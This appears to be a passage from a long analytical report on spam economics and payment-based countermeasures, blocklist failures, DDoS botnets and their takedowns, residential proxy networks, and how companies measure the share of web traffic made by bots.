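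Spam volume began to climb again two weeks after the McColo shutdown, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). *Spam Back to 80 Percent Pre-McColo* (Hines, 2008) reported Symantec's estimate that volume had returned to four fifths of its old level by 23 December. Google dated the full recovery to the second half of March, while Symantec's MessageLabs division dated it to February, according to eWeek. Google's security staff thought that spammers were also rebuilding in ways that would protect them from another such shutdown.

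Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider could discard as many as 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who didn't exist. Afterwards the figure was about 50,000. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of what remained. The botnets had been sending the crudest spam, so the amount caught by the simplest filters fell most. Users of a mail system that relied only on blocklists would therefore have noticed less improvement than users of one that also examined content.

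Persuading two companies to drop a customer was still well worth the effort, because it reduced spam for four months. But the spammers could replace what they lost in the shutdown, and researchers began looking for something irreplaceable to remove.

### Why banks were a better target

By 2010 most spammers worked on commission for online shops, which handled payment and delivery. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this trade from end to end. Over three months they collected nearly a billion links from spam, identified the shops behind them and tried to buy from them 120 times.

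One order shows how spread out the spam business was. A botnet delivered a Viagra advertisement with a link that used a Russian domain name. A machine in China looked up the name, and one in Brazil served the shop's pages. The payment page was in Turkey, the shop's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

Defenders could try to break this chain at any point, but most of the links were cheap to replace. A new domain name cost less than a dollar in bulk, and there were thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked machines. Banks were harder to replace. The 76 purchases that went through involved only 13 of them, and just three banks handled payment for more than 95% of the goods the spam advertised.

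A shop that lost its bank account needed days or weeks to get another, because few banks will knowingly accept such customers. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a later study by many of the same researchers, reports that the shop could also lose the money the bank had been holding back as security, in many cases over a million dollars.

Targeting spammers' payments has two further advantages over filtering. A filter has to check every message, while a single test purchase reveals the bank behind an entire shop, even if billions of messages advertise it. The evidence is also much better, because a spammer can disguise a message but a shop has to send card details to its real bank to get paid. The risk of punishing the wrong party is therefore small.

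The idea was soon tried. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules, and owners of counterfeited brands began making test purchases and reporting the accounts that received the payments. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 of the sales programmes behind the shops for two years and found that nearly every reported account disappeared within 30 days.

| What happened after an account went out of use | Reported accounts (48) | Other accounts (185) |
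|---|---|---|
| The seller stayed with the same bank | 5 | 67 |
| The seller moved to another bank | 33 | 84 |
| The researchers could no longer buy anything | 10 | 34 |

The table suggests that complaints mostly forced sellers to move. The share who vanished was only slightly higher among reported accounts, 21% against 18%. Complaints worked better when they were persistent. In pirated software, they covered every seller and followed each one to its next bank, and the trade largely collapsed. One participant wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for such software. Online pharmacies were bigger and more profitable, and the complaints against them were patchier, so most survived.

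Pharmacies that advertised through spam survived partly by screening their customers. To keep out test buyers, some began telephoning new customers or demanding scans of their driving licences, and one asked for a prescription. Like spam filters, these checks produced false positives, as genuine customers gave up on their orders. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were still going through.

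This remedy only affects spam that sells something by card. Much of the spam in Kaspersky's review for 2025 is fraud, where the criminals want a password, a bank transfer or cryptocurrency, and there is no merchant account to close. The remedy also gives card companies the power to shut down a business without a trial. Levchenko and colleagues acknowledged that the sales may not have been illegal in the countries where the banks were.

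### How much email is spam now?

The usual figures for spam's share of email come from security companies, which count the mail that their own products handle. MessageLabs classed 76% of email as spam in early 2009, according to eWeek. Kaspersky put the share at just over 55% for 2015, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Where does the world's spam come from?* (2016), and at 56% for 2017, according to Bisson (2018). Kaspersky's latest annual figure is 44.99% for 2025, down from about 47% the year before, although the monthly share rose to almost 53% in November.

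There were about three spam messages for every legitimate one in 2009, and there are about 0.8 now. This comparison is rough because MessageLabs and Kaspersky had different customers and may have counted differently. Spam's share can also fall without any drop in spam if people and companies send more legitimate mail. The decline in share is believable, but the figures don't measure how much spam people see, which depends on the filters.

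### Who can still send mail?

For most of email's history, each receiving server decided for itself whether to accept mail from unknown senders. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, since February 2024 anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid unsolicited mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and PowerDMARC's *Gmail Enforcement 2025* names Apple as well. Red Sift (2025), a company that sells help with authentication, adds that a sender's spam rate must stay below 0.3%, or fewer than 15 messages in 5,000.

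Google first enforced its requirements with temporary errors, which tell the sending server to try again later, and began gradually rejecting some mail in April 2024. In November 2025 it announced stricter enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) pointed out that the requirements hadn't changed.

They are sensible requirements, and an honest newsletter can meet them. But one or two companies can now set terms for everybody who sends mail in bulk, which is new. In 2008 only about 3% of the addresses on Storm's mailing lists were at Gmail, and the ten most common domains together made up less than a quarter. Those lists weren't a fair sample of the world's mailboxes, but a rule from Google would clearly have mattered much less then.

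Filtering helped the large providers grow. When a spam campaign hits a provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes, the first few users who mark it as spam protect all the others. A company with 50 mailboxes sees too little of any campaign to do the same, so it either buys a filter or hands its mail to Google or Microsoft. Companies also switch for cost and convenience, and it is hard to say how much of the shift is due to spam.

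The owner of a small server also has trouble sending mail. The bulk rules don't apply to a choir that writes to 200 members, but older defences do. The British provider that Clayton studied refused some mail from any address on Spamhaus's Policy Block List, which covers address ranges, such as those used for home broadband, that aren't supposed to send mail directly. Someone who runs a mail server at home can therefore have mail refused despite following every technical standard and never sending spam.

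The provider also used greylisting, in which a server temporarily rejects the first message from an unfamiliar sender and accepts it if the sender tries again. Most spam software of the time didn't retry. Legitimate servers do, so their mail gets through, but late. The delay mainly affects senders that are new to the receiving server, and a large provider soon becomes familiar.

### When a blocklist rejects everyone

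A shared blocklist can fail for all its users at once. On 31 January 2021 Cisco, which owns the SpamCop blocklist, let the domain spamcop.net expire.

Mail servers consult SpamCop through DNS. To check the address 1.2.3.4, a server looks up the name 4.3.2.1.bl.spamcop.net, as LinuxSecurity's *Countless emails wrongly blocked as spam after Cisco's SpamCop failed to renew* explains. The name exists only if SpamCop has listed the address for sending spam. When the registration of spamcop.net lapsed, a company that fills expired domains with placeholder pages took over the name. Its servers gave a valid answer to every lookup, so every sender checked against SpamCop appeared to be a spammer.

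If SpamCop had stopped responding, most servers would have found no listing and accepted the mail. The fault was worse than an outage because the placeholder returned an answer, and many servers treated any answer as a listing. Checking which address came back would have revealed the error, because SpamCop's real listings always return the reserved address 127.0.0.2 and the placeholder returned a different one.

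Thousands of organisations found their outgoing mail blocked, according to TechRadar's *Cisco antispam tool blocks thousands of emails following domain registration blunder*. Security firms that used SpamCop's blocklist in their own products, including Cisco, began rejecting incoming mail. Libraesva acknowledges in *Cisco's SpamCop service* that its own service did so. HetrixTools (2021), which monitors blocklists for its customers, noticed the sudden rise in listings and stopped using SpamCop the same day. Cisco renewed the domain that evening, but some servers kept blocking mail because they had stored incorrect lookup results. Sophos (2021) warned its customers that the correction might take time to spread.

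A missed domain renewal, which would probably have cost a few dollars, caused this failure without any spammer's involvement. An attacker would have needed real effort to do the same. The senders whose mail bounced had never chosen SpamCop, and most had no contract with anyone who had.

### Contained, but at what cost to openness?

Optimists can cite email as an arms race that defenders have more or less won. Gans and others expected people to abandon email if spam went unchecked, but people still use it. Even in 2008, the big webmail services kept all but a tiny fraction of the Storm botnet's messages out of the inbox, and spam's share of traffic has fallen since. Spammers keep finding ways around each filter, but for ordinary readers spam is only a nuisance.

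On a pessimistic reading, email survived by becoming less open. Mail from an unknown server used to be trusted by default. Now the server's operator has to earn that trust under rules that a few large companies write and can change. Some of the old openness was worth losing, such as the freedom to forge someone else's address. But it has also become harder to run an independent mail server, and that ability was worth keeping.

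Both readings are right. Recipients got most of the benefit, while the harm fell on senders with no reputation, who are few, scattered and easy to overlook. Some of this harm was avoidable. The campaign against the software sellers' banks seriously damaged one branch of spam without blocking any legitimate messages.

Email was also easier to filter than web traffic because a message can wait a few minutes while a server checks it. If the result is uncertain, the filter can put the message in a junk folder, where the recipient may still find it. A website has to accept or block a visitor within a fraction of a second, and it has no similar way to recover visitors it blocks by mistake.

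## Why do attack botnets survive takedowns and larger defences?

A spammer needs someone to read the message, but a DDoS attacker only has to send more traffic than the target can handle. Attacks have become more frequent even though the largest defenders now have many times the capacity needed to absorb any attack on record, and police have seized the control servers of one botnet after another. Cloudflare (2026) reports that it blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. These attacks send floods of traffic meant to fill a target's links or exhaust its equipment.

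### Direct and reflected floods

The operator of a botnet can order hijacked devices to send traffic straight to the target. With enough devices, none has to send much. DataDome (2026), a company that sells bot protection, describes attacks in late 2025 that peaked at 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) per second. Two million devices could reach that peak by sending about 16 megabits per second each, a rate that many home connections support.

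An attacker can also use reflection, which needs far less bandwidth. The attacker sends small queries to servers that answer anyone and forges the return address so that the replies go to the victim. According to Cloudflare (2026), the replies in one such method are tens to hundreds of times larger than the queries. If they are 50 times larger, an attacker who sends 1 gigabit per second directs 50 gigabits per second at the victim. The server owners' only fault is usually that they left the servers open to the public.

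An internet provider can prevent this forgery by refusing to forward traffic whose return address doesn't belong to the customer sending it. As with cleaning up infected computers, the provider pays for the check and strangers get most of the benefit.

A flood of traffic can succeed well before it fills the target's network link. *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a report from NETSCOUT, which sells DDoS protection to internet providers and large companies. The report found that firewalls and similar equipment can run out of resources to process packets, the small units in which data travels, while the link still has spare bandwidth.

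### Mirai and the attack on Dyn

In 2016 the creators of a botnet called Mirai hijacked large numbers of cameras, video recorders and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. They mostly attacked servers for the video game Minecraft, hoping to force the servers' owners to buy protection from a company the creators controlled. Mirai also flooded KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the news site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, with 620 gigabits of traffic per second. The attack, a record at the time, kept the site offline for nearly four days.

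On 21 October 2016, attackers used Mirai against Dyn, a company that ran name servers for many well-known sites. Twitter, Netflix and Reddit became unreachable for many people for parts of that day. The sites' own machines were working, but browsers needed addresses that only Dyn could supply. Machines that got no answer resent their queries, which added to Dyn's load, as retries do in a metastable failure.

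Each of Dyn's customers had made a reasonable decision to hire a specialist, but so many had chosen the same one that a single attack affected them all. Some visitors could still find sites that also used a second DNS company. Few sites had paid for one, presumably because Dyn had seemed reliable enough.

Mirai's creators leaked its code in 2016, and other criminals have built on it since. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) traced almost 2% of network-layer attacks to Mirai variants. These variants account for a much larger share of the traffic. In August 2026 alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes that it attributed to them, about a fifth of all the network-layer attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

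### How big and how common are attacks now?

The 31.4-terabit peak is about 50 times Mirai's 620 gigabits. Most of the growth came in 2025 from Aisuru, a botnet based on Mirai's code. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru's attacks reached 6.35 terabits per second in May and over 22 by late September, and Yoachimik and Pacheco put the botnet's third-quarter record at 29.7.

Aisuru's size is uncertain. KrebsOnSecurity reported 300,000 devices and later 700,000, while Yoachimik and Pacheco estimated between one and four million. If 300,000 devices had produced the 29.7-terabit-per-second attack on their own, each would have sent an average of 99 megabits per second, which is a lot for a home connection. Aisuru therefore probably had more than 300,000 devices, unless its operators combined it with other botnets.

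Attacks on this scale are very rare. The table combines Cloudflare's reports with quarterly counts from The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Network-layer attacks | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 million | 130 |
| Second | 13.2 million | 805 |
| Third | 18.2 million | 251 |

In the second quarter, only about one attack in 16,000 exceeded a terabit per second, and in the third quarter 98% of attacks stayed below a gigabit per second. But Cloudflare says a tenth of a gigabit per second is enough to overwhelm a typical server, so the number of attacks matters more to the owner of an unprotected site than the size of the largest one.

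Other companies' counts are quite different. NETSCOUT recorded 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026, up nearly a quarter on the year before, while Cloudflare counted 23.2 million network-layer attacks in the same months. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that Link11, a European protection company, found a 42% fall in attacks on European organisations.

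All three could be right. Cloudflare counts attacks on its own customers, so its total rises when it gains customers, even if attackers do nothing new. NETSCOUT gets much of its data from internet providers that use its equipment. Attacks also have no natural unit. Some attackers spread their traffic thinly over hundreds of addresses in one network, a method called carpet bombing, which one company may record as a single attack and another as hundreds. Following one company's figures over time is safer than comparing companies, though all of them sell protection and benefit when the threat looks large.

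The companies also seem to disagree about attack methods. NETSCOUT found that direct floods made up 64.4% of attacks in the first half of 2026, and that their share had risen for the third half-year in a row. Cloudflare wrote that attackers were moving from botnet floods to reflection, based partly on a rise in attacks involving DNS. But its own percentages imply that nearly all of these were direct floods of queries against victims' name servers. Reflection through DNS made up only about 1% of all attacks, so NETSCOUT's description is probably better.

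### Why defence favours giant networks

In the third quarter of 2026, 96% of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked ended within ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* describes attacks that go from nothing to full strength almost at once and stay there for only 30 to 70 seconds. By the time an engineer has read the alert, the attack is over, although repairing the damage can take hours. Companies used to be able to wait for an attack and then divert their traffic to a protection service. That is now too slow, so the filters have to run all the time and act without asking anyone. (This has its own dangers, as Microsoft found in 2024 when a faulty defence at its cloud service Azure made an attack worse.)

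The spare capacity also has to exist before the attack begins. Cloudflare has 500 terabits per second of it, spread over more than 330 cities. That is 16 times the record attack of 31.4 terabits per second. Each hijacked device's traffic generally goes to a nearby city, so the attack is split among many cities. An even split of the record attack would be about 95 gigabits per second per city, though real attacks are much less even.

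NETSCOUT doubled the capacity of its protection service to 33 terabits per second in July 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*). The new capacity is barely larger than the record attack, and the old capacity was only about half the size of that attack.

A large network costs less per customer because its customers share the same spare capacity, and attackers rarely hit all of them at once. The operator also learns from every attack. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that nearly 70% of the floods of web page requests that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter of 2025 came from botnets it already knew.

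Smaller protectors have neither advantage. Robert Coelho, who has spent years defending game servers, told KrebsOnSecurity that a company now needs to spend at least a million dollars a month on network capacity alone. Yoachimik and Pacheco say that criminals can rent part of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates the attackers' advantage, since a month of capacity stops many attacks and a rental may pay for only a few, but the gap is still very large.

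A small protection service can lose its own network provider when it is attacked. TCPShield offered free or cheap protection to more than 50,000 Minecraft servers, and a larger company, OVH, carried its traffic. Attacks on TCPShield had been congesting OVH's links in Miami for weeks, and after Aisuru hit TCPShield with more than 15 terabits per second on 8 October 2025, OVH told it to leave. OVH understandably had to consider its other customers, but its decision means that attackers can deprive a target of protection by making it a burden on its provider.

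Larger defences have changed which sites are worth attacking, but they haven't made attacks pointless. A botnet that can't take down a site behind Cloudflare can still take down many others, which gives those sites a strong reason to move to Cloudflare or one of its few rivals. Sites that depended on Dyn relied on a shared service in much the same way.

### The networks that attacks pass through

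Attack traffic leaves hijacked devices through their owners' internet providers. Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the company that now protects TCPShield, examined the October attack and found that 11 of its 20 largest sources were American internet providers. He had seen 500 gigabits per second come through Comcast alone and said such volumes were affecting the providers' other customers. Comcast told KrebsOnSecurity that its network could handle the traffic.

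A later KrebsOnSecurity article quotes NETSCOUT's Roland Dobbins on worse cases, in which outgoing attacks of more than 1.5 terabits per second caused serious trouble at several broadband providers. Some attacks made line cards fail. These cards connect a large router to other lines, and a failed card can cut off customers and networks that nobody meant to attack.

The owner of a hijacked device can suffer too. A reader who commented on the first KrebsOnSecurity article said that a compromised home router in 2024 left every device in the house without usable internet access for about 20 seconds every two or three minutes.

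According to Dobbins, most providers can deal with large incoming attacks but are much less prepared for attacks by their own customers' devices. These attacks now slow the connections of other paying customers, which gives providers more reason to act. In autumn 2025 some of the largest providers began sharing lists of the servers that controlled Aisuru, and more than 800 networks have signed up for a free Cloudflare feed that identifies attacking addresses. But it is much harder to persuade customers to throw away infected television boxes that still work than to sign up for a list.

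### Did the 2026 takedowns reduce attacks?

On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers used to control four botnets, while police in Canada and Germany took action against people suspected of running them. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) names them as Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. (IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday devices with a network connection.) The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices, and Aisuru's operators alone had issued over 200,000 attack commands.

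Cloudflare suggests that the server seizures may explain why attacks above a terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. The dates make that doubtful. The seizures came thirteen days before the second quarter began, and attacks of this size then increased sixfold. If the seizures had crippled the botnets, attacks should have fallen in the second quarter.

The seizures could still be the explanation, since they might have prevented an even worse spring, or the investigation might have frightened operators away only gradually. But the timing better fits the action that Google (2026) and the FBI took on 2 July against NetNut, a residential proxy network whose customers had reportedly used it to infect devices with variants of Mirai. I know of no test of that explanation either. A few operators probably launch most of the giant attacks, so one of them may just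 have stopped for the summer.

Police have also gone after booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks to anyone who pays. In Operation PowerOFF, 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 users of these sites, took down 53 domains and made four arrests. Cloudflare thought the operation might explain a fall in attack traffic after April. But the number of network-layer attacks rose by 38% from the second quarter to the third, and most were short and small, which Cloudflare describes as typical of booters. At best, the operation temporarily reduced total attack traffic, but not the number of attacks.

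Research on earlier takedowns gives little reason to expect a lasting effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examines the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018. It found 58 booter domains under .com, .net and .org alone, so customers had plenty of alternatives. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reviews other attempts to shrink the market. After a large hacking forum banned advertisements for booters, the trade moved to scattered channels on Discord and Telegram. In Britain, online advertisements warned people who searched for attack services that using them was illegal, but the apparent effect vanished soon after the campaign ended.

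Booters need DDoS protection themselves, which gives investigators one advantage. The companies that provide it may have to hand over customer records. The investigation that led to one operator's arrest in 2018 began with the operator's Cloudflare account.

Attackers can change methods as easily as customers change booters. Reflection through CLDAP, a protocol for looking up accounts and machines in a company's directory, rose by 580% in the second quarter of 2026 and fell by 99.5% in the third. Cloudflare's percentages appear to refer to each method's share of attacks. If so, CLDAP attacks dropped from about 1.3 million to about 9,000, while a broad group of other floods grew from about 1.9 million to 5.7 million.

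Cloudflare doesn't explain why CLDAP attacks collapsed. The owners of thousands of exposed servers are unlikely to have fixed them all within three months, so a few large attack services probably switched to another method. A defender who had prepared only for CLDAP attacks would have gained nothing from their disappearance, because the total number of attacks went up.

### Why the devices stay hijacked

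When police seize a botnet's control servers, the infected devices stop receiving instructions but still have the weaknesses that let criminals take them over. In August 2025, American authorities charged the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, a rival of Aisuru, and seized its servers. Dobbins told KrebsOnSecurity that other botnets then divided up Rapper Bot's devices. Even after an owner restarts and cleans such a device, somebody usually hijacks it again within minutes after it reconnects to the internet.

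Operators can also find new devices quickly. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that after Kimwolf, an offshoot of Aisuru, had its control servers taken down, it grew from almost no infected devices to two million in a couple of days.

Most of Kimwolf's devices were cheap Android television boxes with no password or similar protection. They sat behind home routers, which normally stop strangers on the internet from contacting them. Kimwolf's operators got past the routers through IPIDEA, a residential proxy company based in China. IPIDEA failed to stop its customers from reaching other devices on the same home network, so the operators could rent a connection through one device and infect the others.

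IPIDEA told Brundage in December 2025 that the flaw came from an old testing module, which it had since shut down, and Brundage found that the fix worked. Public disclosure in January slowed Kimwolf somewhat. But KrebsOnSecurity reported that by March several other botnets had copied Kimwolf's method and were competing for the same devices. The disclosure was probably necessary, since many households were at risk, but it also showed other criminals how to spread their own botnets.

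Botnet operators do not need much money or experience. KrebsOnSecurity identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of the Kimwolf botnet, and its sources said the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. As long as millions of poorly protected devices remain online, new operators can replace those who are arrested.

### From botnet to residential proxy

A botnet earns money from DDoS attacks only when somebody wants to buy one, and very large attacks attract the police. Renting out devices as residential proxies brings in steadier money and attracts less attention. KrebsOnSecurity reported in October 2025 that the operators of the Aisuru botnet had updated its software to make renting easier. Proxy companies pay app developers a commission to include proxy software in their apps, and botnet operators can collect the same commission by forcing hijacked devices to install it.

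In principle, a device's owner has to agree before others can route traffic through it. IPIDEA says every app containing its software must tell users about this when they first open it, according to iTnews' *Global proxy operator IPIDEA denies Google's malicious intent allegations*. But a criminal who controls a device can accept any agreement on the owner's behalf, so this rule gives little protection against botnets.

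Buyers of proxy access include companies that compare prices, criminals who test stolen passwords and scrapers collecting data for AI. Espionage groups use proxies too. In one week of January 2026, Google saw addresses from the proxy network IPIDEA being used by more than 550 threat groups it tracks, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026).

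The size of the residential proxy market is uncertain. Spur, a company that tracks proxies, counted 250 million residential proxy addresses over 90 days in 2025. Two of the largest proxy companies, Oxylabs and Bright Data, disputed Spur's estimates of their growth, and Spur later corrected some of its figures. Counting addresses can also overstate the number of devices, because home addresses change and one television box can appear under many of them in three months. For this reason, the Chinese security company XLab estimated that Kimwolf had around two million devices, although it had seen 2.7 million addresses.

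Google disrupted IPIDEA's network in January 2026 and says this removed millions of devices from it. The companies that lost capacity then bought replacement capacity from competitors and resold it under their own names. Google therefore concluded that it had to act against several connected networks, and it next targeted NetNut, which had at least two million devices.

Proxy wholesalers may still be a better target than botnets, for the same reason that banks were a better target than spammers. Many brands resell the same few pools of devices, and a wholesaler has to let customers find it. KrebsOnSecurity notes that NetNut's owner, Alarum Technologies, is listed on an American stock exchange. But a proxy company that loses its devices can apparently replace them faster than a pharmacy could find a new bank.

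A household with an infected television box shares its internet address with whoever rents access to it through a proxy service. Google warns that websites and internet providers may flag or block the household's traffic as a result. Banning the address stops the renter only until the proxy service supplies another one, which may take seconds, but the household has to keep using the same connection.

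## How much web traffic is automated, and how is it measured?

Most companies that publish counts now say that bots request more web pages than people do. Thales (2026), the security company that owns the bot-protection firm Imperva, put bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025. Cloudflare, which counts page requests to the millions of sites on its network, put bots at 57.5% in early June 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Bots have now passed human traffic online*, 2026). In 2025, people made an average of 43.5% of the page requests Cloudflare counted, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*.

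The latest detailed figures come from *How bot traffic changed by 2026*, an analysis published by a website-monitoring service. In the week of 20–26 August, people made 38.1% of the page requests that Cloudflare recorded, and bots made the other 61.9%. But bots made only 35.5% of all web requests that week, including those for images, scripts and other files. HUMAN Security, which also sells bot protection, mostly publishes growth rates, but its chief said that about half of the traffic it sees is automated, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026).

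| Whose traffic | Period | Unit | Bots' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thales's customers | 2025 | "Web traffic", not defined further | 53% | Thales |
| Cloudflare's customers | 2025 | Page requests | 56.5% | PPC Land |
| Cloudflare's customers | Early June 2026 | Page requests | 57.5% | Tom's Hardware |
| Cloudflare's customers | 20–26 August 2026 | Page requests | 61.9% | *How bot traffic changed by 2026* |
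| Cloudflare's customers | 20–26 August 2026 | All web requests | 35.5% | *How bot traffic changed by 2026* |
| HUMAN Security's customers | Stated in 2026 | "Online traffic" | About 50% | MediaPost |

Other companies' figures don't fit in the table. Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) gives only AI bots' share of bot traffic, which was nearly 1%. DataDome's best-known figures, described in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026), come from testing whether 21,491 sites let bots in, which can't measure how many bots visit.

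### A share of what?

People often repeat these figures as shares of the wrong total. Thales wrote that bots made up 53% of traffic and that "of that, 40 percent was generated by bad bots", with another 13% from harmless ones. Since 40 and 13 add to 53, both are shares of all traffic, and about three quarters of bot traffic was "bad". IET's *AI bots account for more than half of all web traffic* kept the confusing wording and also described all the bots as AI-driven.

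PPC Land reported that training crawlers accounted for 50.6% "of the total" in the week to 5 June 2026. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the page where Cloudflare publishes such data, labels the breakdown as a share of "automated crawl traffic". The figure can't be a share of all page requests, because AI bots of every kind make only about 5% of them.

The August figures show roughly how small that total is. AI bots made 5.7% of page requests, people 38.1% and non-AI bots 52.8%. The remaining 3.4% is presumably Googlebot, which Cloudflare lists separately because it crawls for both search and AI training. If crawl traffic consists of the AI bots plus Googlebot, it comes to 9.1% of page requests. Googlebot makes up 37% of that, which matches the 37.4% of crawling that Cloudflare recorded as serving both purposes. Crawlers that only collect training data made 39% of crawl requests,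 or about 3.5% of all page requests. The 50.6% recorded in June was probably closer to 5% of all page requests than to half of them.

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) puts training crawlers at 67.5%, but this is a share of AI-driven traffic. Its category of training crawlers also seems broader than Cloudflare's. In HUMAN's list of individual bots, the main training crawlers of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic add up to only 44.5%. To reach 67.5%, the category apparently has to include OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search results.

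The same report attributes about 69% of AI-driven traffic to OpenAI. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), an article in an AI newsletter, misreported this as 69% of all automated traffic. On Cloudflare's network, AI bots make less than a tenth of the page requests that come from bots, so this error could overstate OpenAI's share roughly tenfold.

### How a company decides that a visitor is a bot

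Bots that identify themselves are the easiest to count. Because names are easy to fake, companies can check them against the IP addresses that large operators publish or against a cryptographic signature. HUMAN's researchers found that many requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from somewhere else. Thales found that 41% of bad-bot traffic used the Chrome browser's name.

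Detectors can also spot a bot that hides its name if its address belongs to a data centre, because few people browse from one. Bots that use residential proxies avoid this check, so detectors also look at the browser. Distil Networks' *The 2015 Bad Bot Landscape Report* (2015) describes how moderately skilled bots were caught because they didn't load a page's other files or couldn't run its scripts properly.

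Distil identified the most sophisticated bots mainly by their behaviour. Three measures accounted for 85% of its detections: pages per session, pages per minute and session length. A scraper that spreads its requests over hundreds of thousands of addresses, as PatronView's visitors did in April 2026, keeps all three low.

Detectors make errors in both directions, and the reported total combines them:

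reported share = (bots' true share × fraction of bots caught) + (people's true share × fraction of people wrongly flagged)

Suppose half of a site's traffic is bots, and a detector catches 80% of bot traffic and wrongly flags 5% of human traffic. It flags 42.5% of all traffic, of which 40 points are bots and 2.5 are people. On a site where only 10% of traffic is bots, the same detector flags 12.5%. Its estimate is too high when the true share of bots is below 20% and too low when the share is above 20%.

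A better detector also finds more bots when the traffic hasn't changed. If this one improved to catch 90% of bots, the first site's reported share would rise from 42.5% to 47.5%. Thales's total rose by only two percentage points between 2024 and 2025, so a modest improvement in detection could account for all of it. Thales also claims that the AI requests it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day, but a footnote says it expanded its coverage of AI bots in 2025. Some of the increase may therefore come from the wider coverage. *How bot traffic changed by 2026* found a larger unexplained jump in the bot share reported by Fastly, another CDN company, from 29% to 49% between consecutive editions of one report.

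Wrongly flagging more people would raise the reported share of bots, just as better detection would. If the detector still caught 80% of bots but flagged 15% of people, the reported share would again be 47.5%. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, mentions a University of Bamberg study in which detectors misfired on 7% to 15% of real traffic. The study measured "soft blocks", and a company might not count every visitor blocked this way as a bot, but the result suggests that 5% is not an unreasonably high guess.

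Anyone who knew a detector's error rates could work backwards to the true share:

true share = (reported share − fraction of people flagged) ÷ (fraction of bots caught − fraction of people flagged)

With the original error rates, Thales's 53% would imply that bots made up 64% of traffic. If the detector caught 95% of bots and flagged 10% of people, the actual share would be just under 51%. A detector's true error rates are hard to establish, because a company can't count the bots it has failed to recognise. Distil advertised that it blocked 99.9% of bad bots "without impacting legitimate users", a claim nobody outside the company could have checked. Academic researchers can send test visitors through a detector, but they rarely have access to a large network's traffic, so there is little independent evidence on the totals.

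The same blind spot affects the split between AI bots and others. An AI company's scraper that pretends to be Chrome counts as a non-AI bot if Cloudflare catches it and as a person if Cloudflare doesn't. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the share of Cloudflare's page requests from non-AI bots rose by almost nine percentage points, while the AI bots' share rose by 1.5, but some of that larger rise may have come from AI companies' disguised scrapers.

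### Why the unit matters

Suppose a person and a bot each open ten pages of an online shop. The person's browser also loads 30 images and scripts for each page, about two megabytes in all, while the bot takes only the text, at 50 kilobytes a page. The person looks at popular products, so the CDN has copies of nine of the ten pages. The bot works through the whole catalogue, so the CDN has a copy of only one of its ten. The bot also uses a new address for every page.

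| Unit | Person | Bot | Bot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Visits, if each address counts as one | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| All requests | 310 | 10 | 3% |
| Data | 20 MB | 0.5 MB | 2% |
| Pages the origin server has to build | 1 | 9 | 90% |

All five percentages are correct, and a company could publish any of them as the bot's share of traffic. The shop's owner would care most about the last one if the server were struggling, but none of the published totals measures it. (The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has found that bots account for much more of its expensive traffic than of its page views.)

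Cloudflare's August figures show part of this effect in real traffic. Bots made 61.9% of page requests but 35.5% of all requests, which implies that people made about three times as many requests per page as bots did. This is a rough average, because apps send many requests that don't belong to any page.

Page requests also leave out some human reading. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Rynne Whitnah points out that Google shows people stored copies of some pages, so their visits may never reach the original site. Sandi Besen, also of IBM, adds that an AI research agent may make 20 searches to answer one question. If each search leads to one page, one person's question is counted as 20 bot requests and no human ones.

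### Did bots first pass half in 2024?

Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* (2025) reported that bots made up 51% of web traffic in 2024, overtaking people "for the first time in a decade". In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that bots had just overtaken people "for the first time in the Internet's history". He had expected this to happen in 2027.

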